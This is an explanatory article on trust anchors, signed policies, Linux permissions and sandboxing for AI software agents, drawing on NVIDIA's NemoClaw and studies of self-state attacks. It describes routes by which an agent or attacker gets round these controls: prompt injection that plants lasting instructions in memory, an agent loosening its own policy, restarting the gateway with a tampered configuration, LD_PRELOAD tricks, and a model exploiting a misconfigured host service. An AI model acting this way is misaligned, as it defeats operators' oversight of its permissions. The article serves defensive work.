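# Trust anchors for software agents and the limits of defending against a root-level attacker

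## What is a trust anchor, and why would a software agent need one?

A trust anchor is a piece of data, usually a public key, that a system accepts as correct without proof and uses to check other data. Web browsers use trust anchors to check the identity of websites. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) gives other examples, such as routers and cable boxes that need to check a firmware package (the low-level software built into a device) before loading it.

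A software agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by choosing and running commands on a computer. Its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, will normally want it to run under a policy, which is a file listing the directories the agent may write to, the network addresses it may reach and the commands that need a human's approval. Because that file sits on the same machine as the agent, something has to check each time the agent starts that the policy is still the one the operator wrote. The fixed reference point for that check is called the trust anchor. How hard the anchor is to change depends on who controls the machine.

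### What the standards define

*Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, defines a trust anchor as an entity whose authority the system accepts, represented by a public key and attached data. The key verifies digital signatures. The data limit what the entity has authority over, so a key for approving firmware need not also be good for approving websites. Most of the format is optional, and an anchor can consist of little more than a key and an identifier for it. Such an anchor cannot validate certificates but can still verify other signed objects, such as an agent's policy file.

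Strictly speaking, the anchor is the entity (here, the operator), and the key represents it. Engineers use the term loosely. Reddy and Wallace describe the anchor as a key in their introduction and as something that represents an entity in their list of terms. For an agent's machine, it is more useful to think of the anchor as data, because data can be stored in a file, which an attacker can overwrite. This meaning also includes hashes, the short fingerprints explained below. For example, the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, has signed records, and anyone can download the trust anchors for checking them. *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*, by Abley, Schlyter and colleagues, requires that download to contain hashes of the keys but makes the keys themselves optional.

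Abley and colleagues also explain that trust in an anchor is "assumed and not derived", and that someone decides to trust it outside the system that relies on it. Their example shows why this is necessary. The publisher signs the anchor file, but checking that signature requires another key, so the signature helps only those who already received that key by a route they trust. Each key has to be checked with another until someone decides to trust one without such a check. A self-signed certificate does not help, since anyone can generate a key and use it to sign a certificate for that same key.

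Reddy and Wallace write that trust anchors have only local significance. There is no global register, so a machine's anchors are whatever keys someone has configured on it. Most problems with anchor files arise because, as Reddy and Wallace also note, installing an anchor typically requires only sufficient administrative privilege on the receiving system.

### Other things called root

The word "root" turns up all over this subject, with several unrelated meanings.

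- A root certificate is a certificate (a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given name) that an authority has issued to itself. It is a common package for a trust anchor, and some of the definitions collected in NIST's *trust anchor* glossary entry treat the two as the same thing. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An agent's anchor can do without the package.
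- A root of trust is machinery. The glossary entry for NIST's *roots of trust* describes highly reliable hardware, firmware and software components that perform critical security functions. An example is the unchangeable code in a chip that checks the first piece of software a computer loads. That code does the checking, and the key it checks against is a trust anchor.
- Root, with no further word, is the administrator account of a Unix-like system such as Linux. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives "superuser" as a synonym. Root has nothing to do with certificates.

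Even standards bodies use the term differently. The OPC Foundation, which writes standards for industrial automation, defines a trust anchor as a security capability, which is closer to a root of trust. It counts a certificate as an anchor only if the certificate has extra protection against manipulation, such as storage in a shielded location. Under that definition, a key in an ordinary file would not qualify. It seems better to call the key an anchor wherever it is stored and assess its protection separately, since the OPC definition makes protection part of what an anchor is.

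### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The hashes in the Domain Name System's anchor file, for example, are 64 hexadecimal digits long. Changing one character of the input produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. A program that has a trustworthy copy of a file's hash can therefore use it to check a copy of the file from a source it doesn't trust.

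A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key *sk* computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *P*) over a file *P*. Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can compute Verify(*pk*, *P*, *s*), which accepts only if the signature came from *sk* and covers exactly *P*. Knowing *pk* gives no practical help in forging a signature.

Either a hash or a public key can anchor an agent's policy. A hash *h* matches only the policy *P* for which H(*P*) = *h*, so the anchor must change whenever the policy does. A public key verifies any policy the operator has signed, so the anchor can stay the same for years, but old policies also continue to pass the check. An attacker who has kept last year's looser policy and its signature can put both back, and the check will succeed. (The same concern led Reddy and Wallace to require that anchor-management systems detect replayed updates, which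 could bring a compromised anchor back into use.) One remedy is to number the policies and record the highest number seen, but that record then needs as much protection as the anchor does.

Signatures can also be linked in a chain of trust, where the anchor's key verifies a signed statement containing a second key, the second key verifies a third, and the last one verifies the file in question. An operator might use a chain to let a team sign policies for its own agents without handling the main key. The signatures make the intermediate statements unforgeable, so, as Shirey notes of certificates, a public directory can hold them without having to protect their integrity. The anchor has no signature above it that would expose a change, so it is the only link whose integrity depends wholly on where it is stored.

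### Public, and still worth guarding

People new to the subject tend to assume that a security-critical key must be secret. For a trust anchor this is usually wrong. In their draft guidance for NIST, Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, set out the protection that each type of key needs:

| Key | Must stay secret | Must stay unaltered | Must stay available |
|---|---|---|---|
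| Private signature key | yes | yes | not listed |
| Public signature-verification key | no | yes | yes |

(The "usually" is there because one of the definitions in NIST's glossary also admits symmetric keys, where the same key makes the proof and checks it. Such a key does have to be secret.)

An operator can publish the agent's anchor, and the agent can read it, with no loss of security, but changing it must be impossible. Housley and colleagues say that relying on an incorrect anchor key can have severe consequences, similar to those of a stolen private key. However, a stolen private key works against every machine that holds the matching anchor, though the thief is still restricted by any limits written into that anchor. A substituted anchor works only on the machine where the attacker installed it, but there the attacker can also write the limits.

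### The running example

Suppose an operator sets up an agent as follows.

1. On a computer with no network connection, the operator generates a key pair. The private key stays there. The public key goes onto the agent's machine, into an anchor file that only root can write.
2. The operator writes the policy, signs it on the offline computer, and copies the policy and its signature to the agent's machine.
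3. When the agent is due to start, a checking program reads the anchor, the policy and the signature, and runs the verification.
4. An enforcement point, here the launcher that creates the agent's process, starts the agent under that policy if the verification succeeds and refuses to start it otherwise.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the policy that opens the whole network to the agent. The signature no longer matches, so the agent does not start. The attacker has caused only a nuisance, so the policy file hardly needs defending. Deleting the anchor file has the same effect if the launcher treats a missing anchor as a failure. An attacker who has neither the private key nor an old signed policy that allows the access they want must change something besides the policy file to run the agent under a forged policy, and there are three candidates.

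The attacker generates a new key pair, writes the new public key into the anchor file and signs the forged policy with the new private key. The checking program, working as designed, then verifies the signature successfully because it cannot distinguish this key from the operator's.

The attacker replaces the checking program with one that accepts everything, points the existing program at a different anchor file, or alters a library that the program calls. The real anchor file is unchanged, so an inspector who compares it with the operator's copy will find no difference.

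An attacker can defeat enforcement while leaving the anchor and the checking program intact. Verification correctly fails, but the attacker has altered the launcher to ignore the result or starts the agent without the launcher.

The rest of the system needs protection as well as the anchor. Moving the key into tamper-proof hardware stops an attacker from swapping it, but doesn't help if the checking program no longer uses it. The whole arrangement can be understood as a reference monitor, an old idea in computer security. In Shirey's summary, this is an abstract machine that mediates every access to a system's objects. It should be complete (no access goes round it), isolated (nothing else can modify it) and small enough for people to analyse and test. An altered anchor or checking program is a failure of isolation, and a second way to launch the agent is a failure of completeness. The running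 example is also incomplete because it checks only once, at start-up. After that, everything depends on the sandbox, the set of restrictions that holds the running agent to its policy.

### Levels of control

Whether an attacker can make any of these changes depends on how deep into the machine the attacker's control goes.

| Level | What it is | What control of it allows in the example |
|---|---|---|
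| Agent account | The ordinary user account under which the agent runs | Changing the agent's own files, but not the anchor file |
| Root | The administrator account | Rewriting the anchor file, the checking program and the launcher |
| Kernel | The core of the operating system, which grants or denies every request by a program, root's included | Showing the checking program false file contents, or altering it in memory |
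| Hypervisor | The software that runs virtual machines, where there are any | Altering the memory of a virtual machine, its kernel included, unless special hardware prevents it |
| Firmware | The code that runs before the operating system loads | Altering the kernel or hypervisor during loading |
| Hardware | Processor, memory and storage | Falsifying any result |

The table simplifies real machines. Root is an account and the kernel is code, but on many systems root can load new code into the kernel, so there may be little separation between those two levels. Each virtual machine also has its own root account (guest root), separate from root on the physical machine underneath (host root). In every arrangement, a check cannot verify the levels beneath it. The checking program reads the anchor file through the kernel, for example, so it has to rely on whatever contents the kernel returns.

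NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines the term as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that are responsible for enforcing a security policy. A note in the *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry from ATIS, a North American telecommunications standards body, adds that the TCB's success depends on correct mechanisms, protection of those mechanisms, and correct input of the parameters related to the policy. The trust anchor is one of these parameters, so even correct software will enforce the wrong policy if it holds the wrong key.

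A practical test for whether a component belongs to the trusted computing base is whether the agent could start under a forged policy if that component were hostile. By this test, the base includes the launcher, the checking program and its libraries, the kernel, the firmware and the processor. It also includes every other program that runs as root, even those unrelated to the agent, such as a backup tool or a printer service. The agent itself should be outside the base, since the purpose of the arrangement is to avoid having to trust it.

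### Why agents raise the stakes

Somebody might tamper with the configuration of any server program, but an ordinary one runs fixed code, and an attacker who wants it to do something else must first find a flaw in it. An agent runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) as its normal work, and neither its programmers nor its operator knows beforehand which ones. It therefore starts with the ability to run commands on the machine, which an intruder usually has to find a way to gain.

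The agent also reads text written by strangers, such as web pages, e-mails, and comments in downloaded code. Some of that text may contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Language models do not reliably distinguish the material they are working on from the instructions they are supposed to follow, so someone with no account on the machine may get commands run on it with the rights of the agent's account.

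An agent that writes software may well be able to edit its own settings, too. Even without hostile text, it may loosen a policy rule that blocks a task, much as it would fix any other setting that stood in the way. A signature check against an anchor that the agent cannot write prevents the agent from starting after such an edit. But operators sometimes run agents as root because it makes installing software easier, and an agent running as root can rewrite the anchor file too.

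## How does a root-owned anchor file stop a sandboxed agent?

The kernel uses a simple comparison to stop an agent with an ordinary account from rewriting the anchor file. Every process on a Unix-like system runs under an account, identified by a number called the user ID, or UID. Root has UID 0; suppose the agent has 1000. Every file has an owner and a group (a named set of accounts). When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's account and groups with the file's owner and group, without using encryption or a secret.

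### Owners and mode bits

In the running example, the operator gives the anchor a directory of its own:

```
drwxr-xr-x  root root  /etc/agent/            0755
-r--r--r--  root root  /etc/agent/anchor.pub  0444
```

The number at the end of each line is the mode. Its last three digits give the permissions of the owner, the group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, with 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. So 0444 lets everyone read the file and gives nobody write permission, while 0755 gives the owner all three permissions and everyone else only reading and executing. On a directory, the read bit allows listing the names in it, the execute bit allows passing through to the files inside, and the write bit allows adding, removing or renaming entries.

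The agent's account is not root and does not belong to root's group, so the last digit applies to it.

| The agent tries to | The kernel consults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the anchor | Mode of the file | Succeeds |
| Overwrite it, append to it or cut it short | Mode of the file | EACCES |
| Change its mode | Owner of the file | EPERM |
| Delete it | Mode of the directory | EACCES |
| Rename it | Mode of the directory | EACCES |
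| Move another file over it | Mode of the directory | EACCES |
| Create a new file beside it | Mode of the directory | EACCES |

Here, the error code EACCES ("permission denied") means that the mode bits forbid the action, and EPERM ("operation not permitted") means that only the file's owner or a privileged process may do it.

In the rows on deleting and renaming, the kernel ignores the file's own mode. A directory is a list of names, each pointing to an inode, the record that holds a file's owner, its mode and the location of its contents. Deleting a file removes a name from the directory and leaves the contents alone. The same rule appears in the manual of illumos, another Unix-like system, where deletion fails with EACCES if the process may not write to the directory that contains the name.

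If the operator had put the same root-owned, read-only file in the agent's home directory instead, the agent could not have edited it, but it could have written a different key to a new file and moved that file over the anchor. The checking program would then have opened the usual path and found the attacker's key. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested this on Linux. Using the agent's account, they tried to overwrite a file in the agent's workspace, append to it, truncate it, move another file over it, delete it, and reset its permissions before overwriting it. They judged success by the state of the file afterwards, not by whether the kernel returned an error. When the agent owned the file and its mode was 0444, the kernel blocked only the direct overwrite, the append and the truncation. Giving the file to root also blocked the permission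 reset, but the agent could still delete or replace the file because the directory was not protected.

The agent must also be unable to write to any directory on the path from the filesystem root to the anchor. If it could write to `/etc`, for example, it could rename the root-owned `/etc/agent` and create another directory under the old name. On an ordinary Linux system, the agent already can't write to `/etc`, so it is a sensible place for the anchor.

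Shared directories such as `/tmp` are a partial exception. Every account can write there, but the directory has a sticky bit, so only a file's owner, the directory's owner or a privileged process can delete the file, according to the Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*. The agent therefore could not delete a root-owned anchor in `/tmp`. But many systems empty `/tmp` when they restart, and afterwards whichever account creates the file first owns it.

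The checking program, its libraries and the launcher need the same protection as the anchor. The signature protects the policy file against forgery, and root ownership keeps the agent from replacing it with an old signed policy. Removing root's own write permission (0444 rather than 0644) mostly guards against accidental changes, since root can normally bypass permission checks.

### What the sandbox adds

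Correct permissions already stop the agent, but further restrictions help when an operator gets one mode or directory wrong, or when the agent obtains the rights of another account (privilege escalation).

A mount attaches a filesystem to a place in the directory tree. If the operator mounts it read-only, the kernel refuses every change made through that mount, whoever owns the files. Deleting a file, for instance, fails with a distinct error, EROFS. Mistakenly setting the anchor's mode to 0666 would then do no harm. However, a process with enough privilege can mount the filesystem again as writable.

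Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, attaches restrictions to processes rather than to files. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes it as stackable, meaning that its rules add to the existing access controls, so it can refuse what the mode bits allow but can't allow what they refuse. A process needs no privilege to use it. The launcher lists the actions permitted in each directory tree, applies the list to itself and then starts the agent. The agent and everything it starts inherit the restrictions. If the launcher permitted writing only beneath the workspace, the agent couldn't write to `/etc/agent` even if somebody had made that directory writable.

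In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Landlock, AppArmor and the immutable flag each blocked all six operations. AppArmor is a kernel facility that enforces rules an administrator writes for particular programs. The immutable flag is a mark on the inode that forbids any change to the file until a privileged process removes the flag. The tests are good evidence for those six operations on one file and one filesystem, but they don't prove that no other route exists.

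Linux also divides root's powers into separate units called capabilities, and a process can hold some without the others. According to *capabilities(7)* in the Linux man-pages, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses the checks on reading, writing and executing files, and CAP_FOWNER bypasses the rule that only the owner may change a file's mode. An agent with UID 1000 and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE could overwrite the anchor even though `ls` would show nothing wrong with the file. Containers, which are groups of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of the files, often start as root and switch to an ordinary account later, so it is easy to leave a process with some of root's capabilities by mistake. A well-designed launcher therefore removes capabilities from the bounding set, which limits what a process and its descendants can gain by starting other programs.

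Setuid programs are the remaining gap. The kernel runs a setuid program, such as `sudo`, with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. If root owns the program and it has a flaw, or is configured to let the agent's account run anything without a password, the agent can become root without first getting past the anchor's permissions. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes a flag that addresses this. Once a process has set the flag, starting a setuid program no longer changes the process's UID, and capabilities attached to program files no longer add to the process's own. Child processes inherit the flag and cannot clear it.

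The Linux kernel documentation describes the flag's limits. It applies only to privilege changes that happen when a process starts a program. A process that already has the privilege can still switch accounts, and any process can still receive an open file from another process. The flag also does not repair flaws in the kernel, which an agent could exploit without starting a setuid program.

### NVIDIA's configuration hash

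NVIDIA's NemoClaw package runs OpenClaw, an open-source, self-hosted agent, inside a sandboxed container. NemoClaw contains a weak and a strong version of the same anchor.

OpenClaw keeps its settings, including which model receives the agent's requests, in `/sandbox/.openclaw/openclaw.json`. The agent runs under an account named `sandbox`, which by default owns both the file and its directory so the agent can install skills and adjust its own configuration. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* warns that, with this default, the agent could redirect its requests to a model endpoint that an attacker controls. The attacker would then choose the agent's next commands. NemoClaw limits where such an endpoint could be by refusing connections to any address not on a list, but operators can and do add to the list.

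The container image also includes a SHA-256 hash of the configuration, in a file called `.config-hash`. In the default state, the `sandbox` account also owns that file, and NVIDIA writes that it "is not a tamper-proof trust anchor". An attacker who changes the configuration can compute and store the new hash with one more command, so a mismatch at start-up doesn't stop the agent. Enforcing the hash would do little to stop an attacker, and it would lock out an agent that had legitimately changed a setting without updating the hash.

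When root owns the hash file and nobody can write to it, NemoClaw refuses to start the agent if the hash doesn't match. The algorithm and the comparison are the same as before, and only the file's owner and mode differ. NVIDIA recommends locking the configuration after set-up for always-on assistants that handle sensitive work, and considers the writable default appropriate for development. That division seems fair, though only operators who read the documentation are likely to use the stronger setting.

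NemoClaw surrounds the hash with most of the protections described above. The container mounts `/usr`, `/lib` and `/etc` read-only, because an agent that could write to `/usr` could replace programs such as `curl` or `node`. The start-up script fixes the list of directories searched for commands, so the agent cannot plant a fake `git` that the script would find first. The script also drops ten capabilities, including CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, then drops five more, including CAP_FOWNER, when it switches to the `sandbox` account.

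Several of these steps are best-effort. NemoClaw silently skips the Landlock rules on kernels older than 5.13, which don't have Landlock. If the tool that removes capabilities is missing, the script logs a warning and continues. An operator who relies on these layers has to check on the running machine that they took effect.

In May 2026, the default modes were 700 for the directory and 600 for the file, so only `sandbox` and root had access. By August, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control* gave them as 2770 and 660, which let members of the `sandbox` group write too. (The leading 2 makes new files inherit the directory's group.) The container's root process belongs to that group. NVIDIA explains that the process needs the membership to reach the agent's files because it has given up capabilities. Without CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, root has to obey mode bits like any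 other account.

### Locking a file the agent has already touched

In the running example, root owned the anchor file from the beginning. NemoClaw has a harder task because it locks files that the agent used to own and may have set up in advance to get around the lock.

When a process opens a file, the kernel checks its permissions and returns a number, called a file descriptor, which the process uses for all later reads and writes. The kernel does not check the mode bits again. An agent could therefore open both the configuration and the hash for writing while it still owns them, and keep the process running. After the operator gives both files to root and sets them to 0444, the agent can still write through the old descriptors. It can change both files so that the hash matches the configuration at the next start, while a listing still shows them as root-owned and read-only.

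The locking program can fix this by replacing the file instead of changing its owner and mode in place. It copies the contents to a new inode, sets the owner and mode there, and moves the copy over the old name. The agent's descriptor still leads to the old inode, which the checking program no longer reads. NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, a preview page, describes this as publishing a fresh inode and gives the same reason for it. The replacement also cuts off hard links, which are other names for the old inode. It doesn't help if the agent altered the configuration before the lock, because the copy keeps those changes. The operator has to inspect the contents first, or lock them before the agent's first run.

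Links create another danger, because the locking program runs as root in a directory tree that the agent has arranged. The agent could replace one of its directories with a symbolic link, a name that stands for another path, and point it at a directory owned by root. A simple program that walks the tree and changes owners would follow the link, and when the operator later unlocked the configuration, it would give root's directory to the agent. A hard link from the agent's tree to one of root's files could have the same effect, although many Linux systems restrict the creation of such links. Checking for links first isn't enough, since the agent can swap a directory for a link between the check and the change of owner.

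NVIDIA's helper opens each trusted directory once and works from that descriptor, so a later rename doesn't divert it. The helper does not follow symbolic links. It checks owners, modes and link counts, and confirms the resulting state before it reports success. If any check fails or gives an ambiguous result, the operation stops. Root owns the helper, which has mode 0500, so the agent can neither change nor run it. NVIDIA treats a compromise of root on the host as out of scope. A separate record of the locked files' hashes, kept on the host, is meant for some of the out-of-scope cases.

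### When supervisor and agent share an account

NemoClaw can run in two arrangements. In the direct one, a supervisor process runs as root, the gateway (the long-running OpenClaw process that uses the configuration) runs under its own account, and the agent runs as `sandbox`. In the other, OpenShell, the sandbox software NemoClaw builds on, manages the processes, and the supervisor, gateway and agent all run as `sandbox`.

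Processes with the same UID have few defences against one another. One can stop another with a signal and, unless further rules forbid it, read and alter its memory through the interface that debuggers use. NVIDIA describes a simpler "fake-HOME" attack, in which the agent kills the gateway and restarts it with a tampered configuration. The name presumably refers to the HOME variable, which programs use to find their settings. The root-owned configuration and its hash remain intact, but the gateway no longer uses them, which is a failure of completeness in reference monitor terms.

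NVIDIA has added a controller that checks the gateway's identity before acting, using its process number, start time, parent, user IDs, command line and other details. This prevents accidents, such as sending a signal to an unrelated process that has since received the gateway's old process number. NVIDIA states that the controller cannot prove where a process came from if the agent running under the same UID is malicious. NVIDIA plans to remove this arrangement once OpenShell offers a root-owned supervisor or a separate account for the gateway.

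NVIDIA attributes the shared account to the no-new-privileges flag, which it says prevents `gosu` from switching accounts. The flag is probably only part of the reason, because a root process can still switch accounts under it, according to the kernel documentation. NVIDIA also describes this as a non-root mode. A start-up script that doesn't begin as root has no right to switch accounts, and the flag prevents it from gaining that right through a setuid program. An operator can have both separate accounts and the flag if a root process creates the accounts before the flag is set.

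### A check that runs in the agent's own account

The same weakness appears in simpler set-ups, where a developer starts the agent from a terminal and everything, including the checking program, runs under the developer's account. The check can fail even if root owns the anchor file, the checking program and its libraries.

A process inherits environment variables from the process that started it, and some of these, such as `LD_PRELOAD`, make the system load an additional library into a program before it runs. That library can replace the function that verifies signatures with one that always accepts. The Linux kernel documentation notes that the loader handles these variables differently for setuid programs, because an unprivileged parent could otherwise subvert a privileged child, but an ordinary checking program doesn't have this protection. The agent can set the variable in a start-up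 file such as `.bashrc`, which the developer's next terminal session will read, so the agent doesn't need to be running when the check happens.

An agent that can change start-up files or scheduled jobs may be able to run code outside its sandbox. A scheduled job under the agent's account doesn't inherit the Landlock rules or the no-new-privileges flag, whereas a copy of the agent started from inside the sandbox inherits both and so gains nothing. The sandbox therefore has to deny the agent write access to every file from which that account's programs will later start. Allowing writes only in a workspace does this more reliably than listing forbidden files. It is safer still to run the checking program and the launcher under another account, with a cleaned environment, and to switch to the agent's account only after the check has succeeded.

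Some checks also depend on a secret that the agent can read. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) presents Rel(AI)Build, a tool that manages the instruction and permission files that steer coding agents. Such a tool is of interest because Madatha's survey of 10,008 public code repositories found that about 10 per cent of the configuration files it tracked were exact copies of files in other, independent repositories, with no record of where they came from. When Rel(AI)Build installs a file, it compares the file's hash with a registry and records the file in a lockfile.

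The tool protects the lockfile with an HMAC, a hash that depends on a key as well as the contents. For key *k* and lockfile *L*, the HMAC is *t* = HMAC(*k*, *L*), and a checker recomputes *t* from its own copy of *k*. The key is symmetric, so anyone who can check an HMAC can also make one. By default the tool derives *k* from the lockfile's path and keeps it on the same machine. Any process under the same account can read *k*, write a different lockfile *L*′ and compute HMAC(*k*, *L*′), which the checker will accept.

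Madatha says so and claims only that the stamp detects accidents, such as a botched merge. The tool's audit log has a similar limit. In the published procedure, the verifier recomputes each line's hash from that line alone, with no key, so a process that can write to the log could alter a line and store a new hash with it. The tool stopped all ten cases of tampering in Madatha's tests, but those tests changed a file without changing its recorded checksum, and an attacker with the agent's account would change both.

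Hiding the key in a root-owned file with mode 0400 would work only if the checking program ran under a different account from the agent, because a program in the agent's account couldn't read the key either. A public key doesn't need to be secret, so storing one in a root-owned file with mode 0444 avoids this problem. Madatha suggests an organisational signing key as an upgrade but has not yet implemented it.

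### Files the agent has to write

An operator can deny an agent write access to its policy because the agent never needs to change it. But the agent does need to write some of the other text that steers it. A self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw keeps a memory of earlier sessions, notes on its user and lists of recurring tasks, and it reads these back when deciding what to do. If someone tricks it into writing "always send reports to this address as well" into its memory, the instruction will persist into later sessions.

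Chen and colleagues call these files self-state, and they call an attack on them through the agent's own write permissions a self-state attack. They assume that an attacker has taken over the agent's decisions, for example by prompt injection, and ask what the operating system can still do. They also assume that the kernel and the defensive programs are sound. The defences run under an account that the agent cannot use.

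For a file *R*, let L(*R*) be the set of operations that the agent legitimately performs on it and A(*R*) the set that an attacker performs through the agent. In the first version of the study, Chen and colleagues argued that A(*R*) ⊆ L(*R*), meaning that every attack operation is also a legitimate one. They concluded that no permission rule can block the attacks without also blocking normal work. This is too strong as a general claim. An agent may never have a proper reason to delete the file that describes its role, in which case a rule against deleting it blocks no normal work.

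The current version makes a narrower claim. Let π(*x*) be the information a given defence has about an operation *x*: the account, the file, the kind of operation and details such as the size of the change. If an attack *a* and a legitimate update *ℓ* have π(*a*) = π(*ℓ*), a defence that uses only this information must treat them alike. The claim covers only these matching pairs, and it does not rule out a defence that uses more information, such as the contents or the agent's current task. Matching pairs are easy to find for memory files, which the agent updates all the time.

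To test defences systematically, Chen and colleagues laid out a matrix of attacks on an agent's memory, instructions and configuration. An attack can change text in place, add text, delete it, or alter permissions so that the agent can no longer read the file. Altering permissions can matter as much as an edit, because an agent that treats an unreadable rules file as missing will carry on without the rules. Edits range in size from the whole file down to four bytes or fewer, enough to flip a setting from true to false. After removing combinations that make no sense, they had 23 cells (nine each for memory and instructions, and five for configuration), which they turned into 43 concrete operations.

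Judging a defence also requires a record of normal behaviour. The researchers ran a simplified version of OpenClaw on coding, knowledge work, system operations and general assistance, using tasks partly from public benchmarks and partly their own. They used 176 clean runs to train the detectors that need training and kept 60 others to measure false alarms. In 32 of those 60, the agent changed its own state during normal work. The researchers also did 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, malicious text in a message, a file or a tool's output got the model to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the deletion or permission change directly under the agent's account.

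The immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock stopped every operation in the single-file tests. But all three also blocked the agent from making an update that the operator had approved.

Detection went no better:

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a protected file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
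| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the kernel | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual patterns in a graph of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Size and timing, per type of work | Writes of unusual size or at unusual intervals | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree (CART) | Similar features, learned from examples | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged every normal run in which the agent had written to its own state and no other normal runs, so it was detecting changes rather than attacks. STIDE caught every attack but also raised an alarm on nearly every harmless run, which makes it useless as an alarm. The much better results for the last two detectors cover only the 23 attacks that wrote to a file in a measurable way, because these detectors cannot assess the other 32. The false-alarm rates are also rough, since the 60 runs come from only 20 different tasks. The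 95 per cent interval for AIDE's rate runs from about 33 to 73 per cent.

In all 21 attacks and 21 matching clean runs, the monitoring identified the changed file and the responsible process. Where the malicious text had arrived in a file, Chen and colleagues could trace a chain from reading that file to writing the agent's state in 12 of 13 cases. But the chain did not distinguish attacks from normal work. They found the same kind of chain in all 13 matching clean runs, because the agent is meant to read documents and make notes about them.

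Backups did better, provided that the agent could not reach them. When the attack damaged only the agent's files, copies under the agent's own account and copies under a protected account both restored them. When it also destroyed every backup within reach, only the protected copies survived. Protected storage restored the files byte for byte in all eight further attacks tested. Somebody still has to notice the attack and pick a copy from before it, and restoring that copy discards whatever the agent has legitimately written since. The amount lost depends on the work, since a coding session changed 0.15 state files on average and an operations session changed 2.09.

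The exact numbers are weak evidence about other set-ups, because Chen and colleagues used one simplified agent on Linux. They also carried out the deletions and permission changes themselves, and did not show that a model could be induced to make them. The difficulty with prevention should still apply to other systems, because it follows from the information available to a permission rule.

A trust anchor does not remove that difficulty. The operator cannot sign next week's memories in advance, and if the agent holds a key to sign them itself, an attacker who controls the agent can use the key too. The anchor can still limit the damage. A corrupted memory may lead the agent to misuse every permission the policy grants, but it can't add permissions as long as the policy and the sandbox are outside the agent's reach. Operators can also keep the set of writable files small. Chen and colleagues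 point out that an agent has to update some of its state in normal operation, such as its record of past sessions, while other parts may change only with an operator's approval. Those other parts can be owned by root and signed, like the policy. NemoClaw's lock divides files in a similar way. According to NVIDIA's preview page, it closes the directories for skills, plugins and memory but leaves the session records writable.

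For what remains, Chen and colleagues propose making each update a separate decision. The agent could write only during a set phase, or it could submit its changes to a broker, which runs under another account and is the only program allowed to write to the files. The file owners and modes described above can enforce either arrangement. To decide which changes to accept, the broker needs more information than a path and a file size, such as the text of the change, the current task or a human's approval.

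## What changes once the attacker has root?

The broker, the locked configuration and the anchor file are all safe because the kernel refuses requests from the agent's ordinary account that it would grant to root. Once an attacker becomes root, the kernel grants them those requests too. In the running example, the attacker can replace the key in `/etc/agent/anchor.pub` with their own and leave the file with the same owner and mode.

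The attacker needs root only long enough to replace the trust anchor with their own key. Afterwards, the agent can keep running under its ordinary account, and the checking program will accept any policy the attacker signs until someone compares the anchor with the operator's own copy. Fixing the flaw that let the attacker in doesn't restore the original key.

### How an attacker becomes root

The causes of privilege escalation fall into four rough classes.

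A kernel flaw is a programming error in the kernel. The kernel makes every permission decision and can access all of the machine's memory, so an error there can give an ordinary process root's rights regardless of file modes. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can also give a process inside a container control of the host.

In a misconfiguration, every program works as designed, but the operator has left something open, such as a scheduled job that runs as root and takes its commands from a directory the agent can write to. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) associates these mistakes with developer tools and fast-moving agent prototypes. It also cites a 2024 security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured service on the host and used it to read protected files.

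One way to find such mistakes is to try the forbidden actions and see whether they fail. OpenParallax, an agent system presented in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), does this every time it starts. Before the language model receives any input, the agent process tries to write a file on the host, read a known host file, connect to an unauthorised address and reach the system's trusted process through `/proc`, the directory where Linux presents information about running processes. If any attempt succeeds, OpenParallax refuses to start. The probes find only the openings Fokou thought to test, but running them is still better than assuming the configuration is right.

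Excessive rights are ones the operator granted on purpose but the agent didn't need, such as permission to run any command through `sudo` or a capability like CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE. Marchand and colleagues count over-broad capabilities as misconfigurations, and the difference is small. The distinction still seems useful because someone who reviews a configuration for mistakes will tend to pass over a permission that a colleague chose deliberately. An agent that runs as root is the extreme case and needs no escalation.

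A container runtime creates containers and starts processes in them. It commonly runs as root on the host and handles files and requests that processes in the container can influence. A flaw in the runtime can therefore let an attacker escape the container and reach the host, even if the kernel is sound and the operator has configured everything correctly.

Careful configuration deals with misconfigurations and excessive rights. Known flaws in kernels and runtimes require prompt patching, as Marchand and colleagues point out, but patching can't remove a flaw nobody has reported. An attacker may also become root without involving the agent, for example by stealing an administrator's password.

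### Guest root and host root

In its simplest form, the running example has no container. The machine has one root account, and that account can rewrite the anchor file.

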